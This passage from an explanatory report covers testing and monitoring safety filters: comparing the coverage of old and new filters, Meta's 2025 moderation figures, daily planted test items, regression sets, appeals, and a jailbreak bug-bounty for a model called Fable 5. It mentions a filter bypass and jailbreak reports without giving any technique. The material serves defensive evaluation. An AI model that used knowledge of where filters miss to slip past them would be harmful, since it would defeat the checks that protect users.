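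To show convincingly that coverage has held, a company would report the coverage of the old and new filters on the same items with the same labels, along with the number of items. It would also report how much of the drop in alarms came from a new policy and how much came from fewer mistakes. It can publish all of this without revealing the test items.

### Meta's 2025 change

Meta has published figures for both false positives and missed violations after loosening its automated moderation of Facebook and Instagram. These systems check people's posts, not model outputs, but reducing one kind of error can likewise increase the other.

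In January 2025 Meta announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, it would generally wait for a user report before acting. It would also require more confidence before removing anything. The company estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes.

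In its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. The same report gave the prevalence of violating posts, which is the share of all views that go to posts that break the rules:

| Facebook posts | Prevalence, late 2024 | Prevalence, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% |
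| Violent and graphic content | 0.06–0.07% | About 0.09% |

Meta said that prevalence was largely unchanged in most other areas. It attributed the rise in bullying to a burst of bullying posts in March. The prevalence of violent content rose by more than a third, which Meta attributed to both an increase in sharing and its own work to reduce mistakes.

Meta's false positives fell a lot, and people saw more of some kinds of harmful content, partly as a result. It is harder to tell how much coverage Meta lost, because prevalence depends on how much violating material people post as well as on how much the filter catches, and Meta's figure for mistakes covers only the United States. Meta also relaxed some of its rules in the same month, including those on hateful conduct, so posts that the new rules permit no longer count as violations.

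Meta estimates the prevalence of violations by labelling a random sample of the content that passed its filters and was viewed. This is practical because violations are fairly common. Their rate of 0.07% is about fourteen times the rate of harmful outputs among those that the filter in the running example lets through. A chatbot company with similar traffic would need a much larger sample to measure as precisely how often its filter misses harmful outputs.

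### After release

A test result applies only to the filter, model and traffic that were tested. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, so a company that builds on such a model has to repeat its tests every few months even if it never changes its filter. It should also repeat them when it adds a language, a tool or a new group of customers, and when the distribution of scores shifts for no obvious reason.

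Between full tests, the team can detect a sudden loss of coverage by sending planted items through the live system each day. Suppose the bank draws 100 harmful items at random from a large set every day. With 95% coverage, the filter should miss about five. An alert set at 11 or more misses would go off by chance about once in three months, but on nine days in ten if coverage fell to 85%. With ten items a day, the team would need more than a week to collect as much evidence.

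The team should also keep a regression set, a growing collection of past misses, and test every new version of the filter on it. For example, a later update meant to reduce false positives could easily undo the fix Anthropic made after the June bypass, and a regression test would detect this.

Testing a detector only on past misses isn't enough, because retraining it on new examples can make it miss items it used to catch. Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend also including those items in the test, sorted by the kind of text. If the bank retrains its detector to recognise phone numbers with extensions, it should check that the detector still finds ordinary ones. They propose this process but don't test it.

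The team has probably used the regression set to write rules or train the detector, so a high score on it shows only that old problems haven't returned. For each new miss, the team can write ten variations and keep half of them away from whoever repairs the filter. If the repaired filter catches the half used in the repair but misses the rest, it has memorised the example.

Appeals are a good way to find false positives. A customer who can't get an answer about a mortgage has good reason to press "This block was a mistake", and a cluster of appeals can help the team find a bad rule within hours. But nobody appeals when the filter lets through something they wanted. A customer whose account number appeared in a stranger's chat would complain if they knew, but they will probably never find out.

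People have to look for misses before they can report them. Anthropic runs a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. The number of reports depends on what researchers choose to attack, so it is weak evidence of coverage. A month with few reports may only mean that researchers were testing another model.

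When a miss turns up, the team should search its logs for others like it before repairing the filter. Suppose a customer reports that a bank's chatbot showed someone else's account number with a space after every digit. A search for that format might find one case or three hundred, and the bank has to warn every customer whose number was shown. If the logs contain only masked values, the team can still search for replies with long runs of single masked digits, then check the account records behind them.
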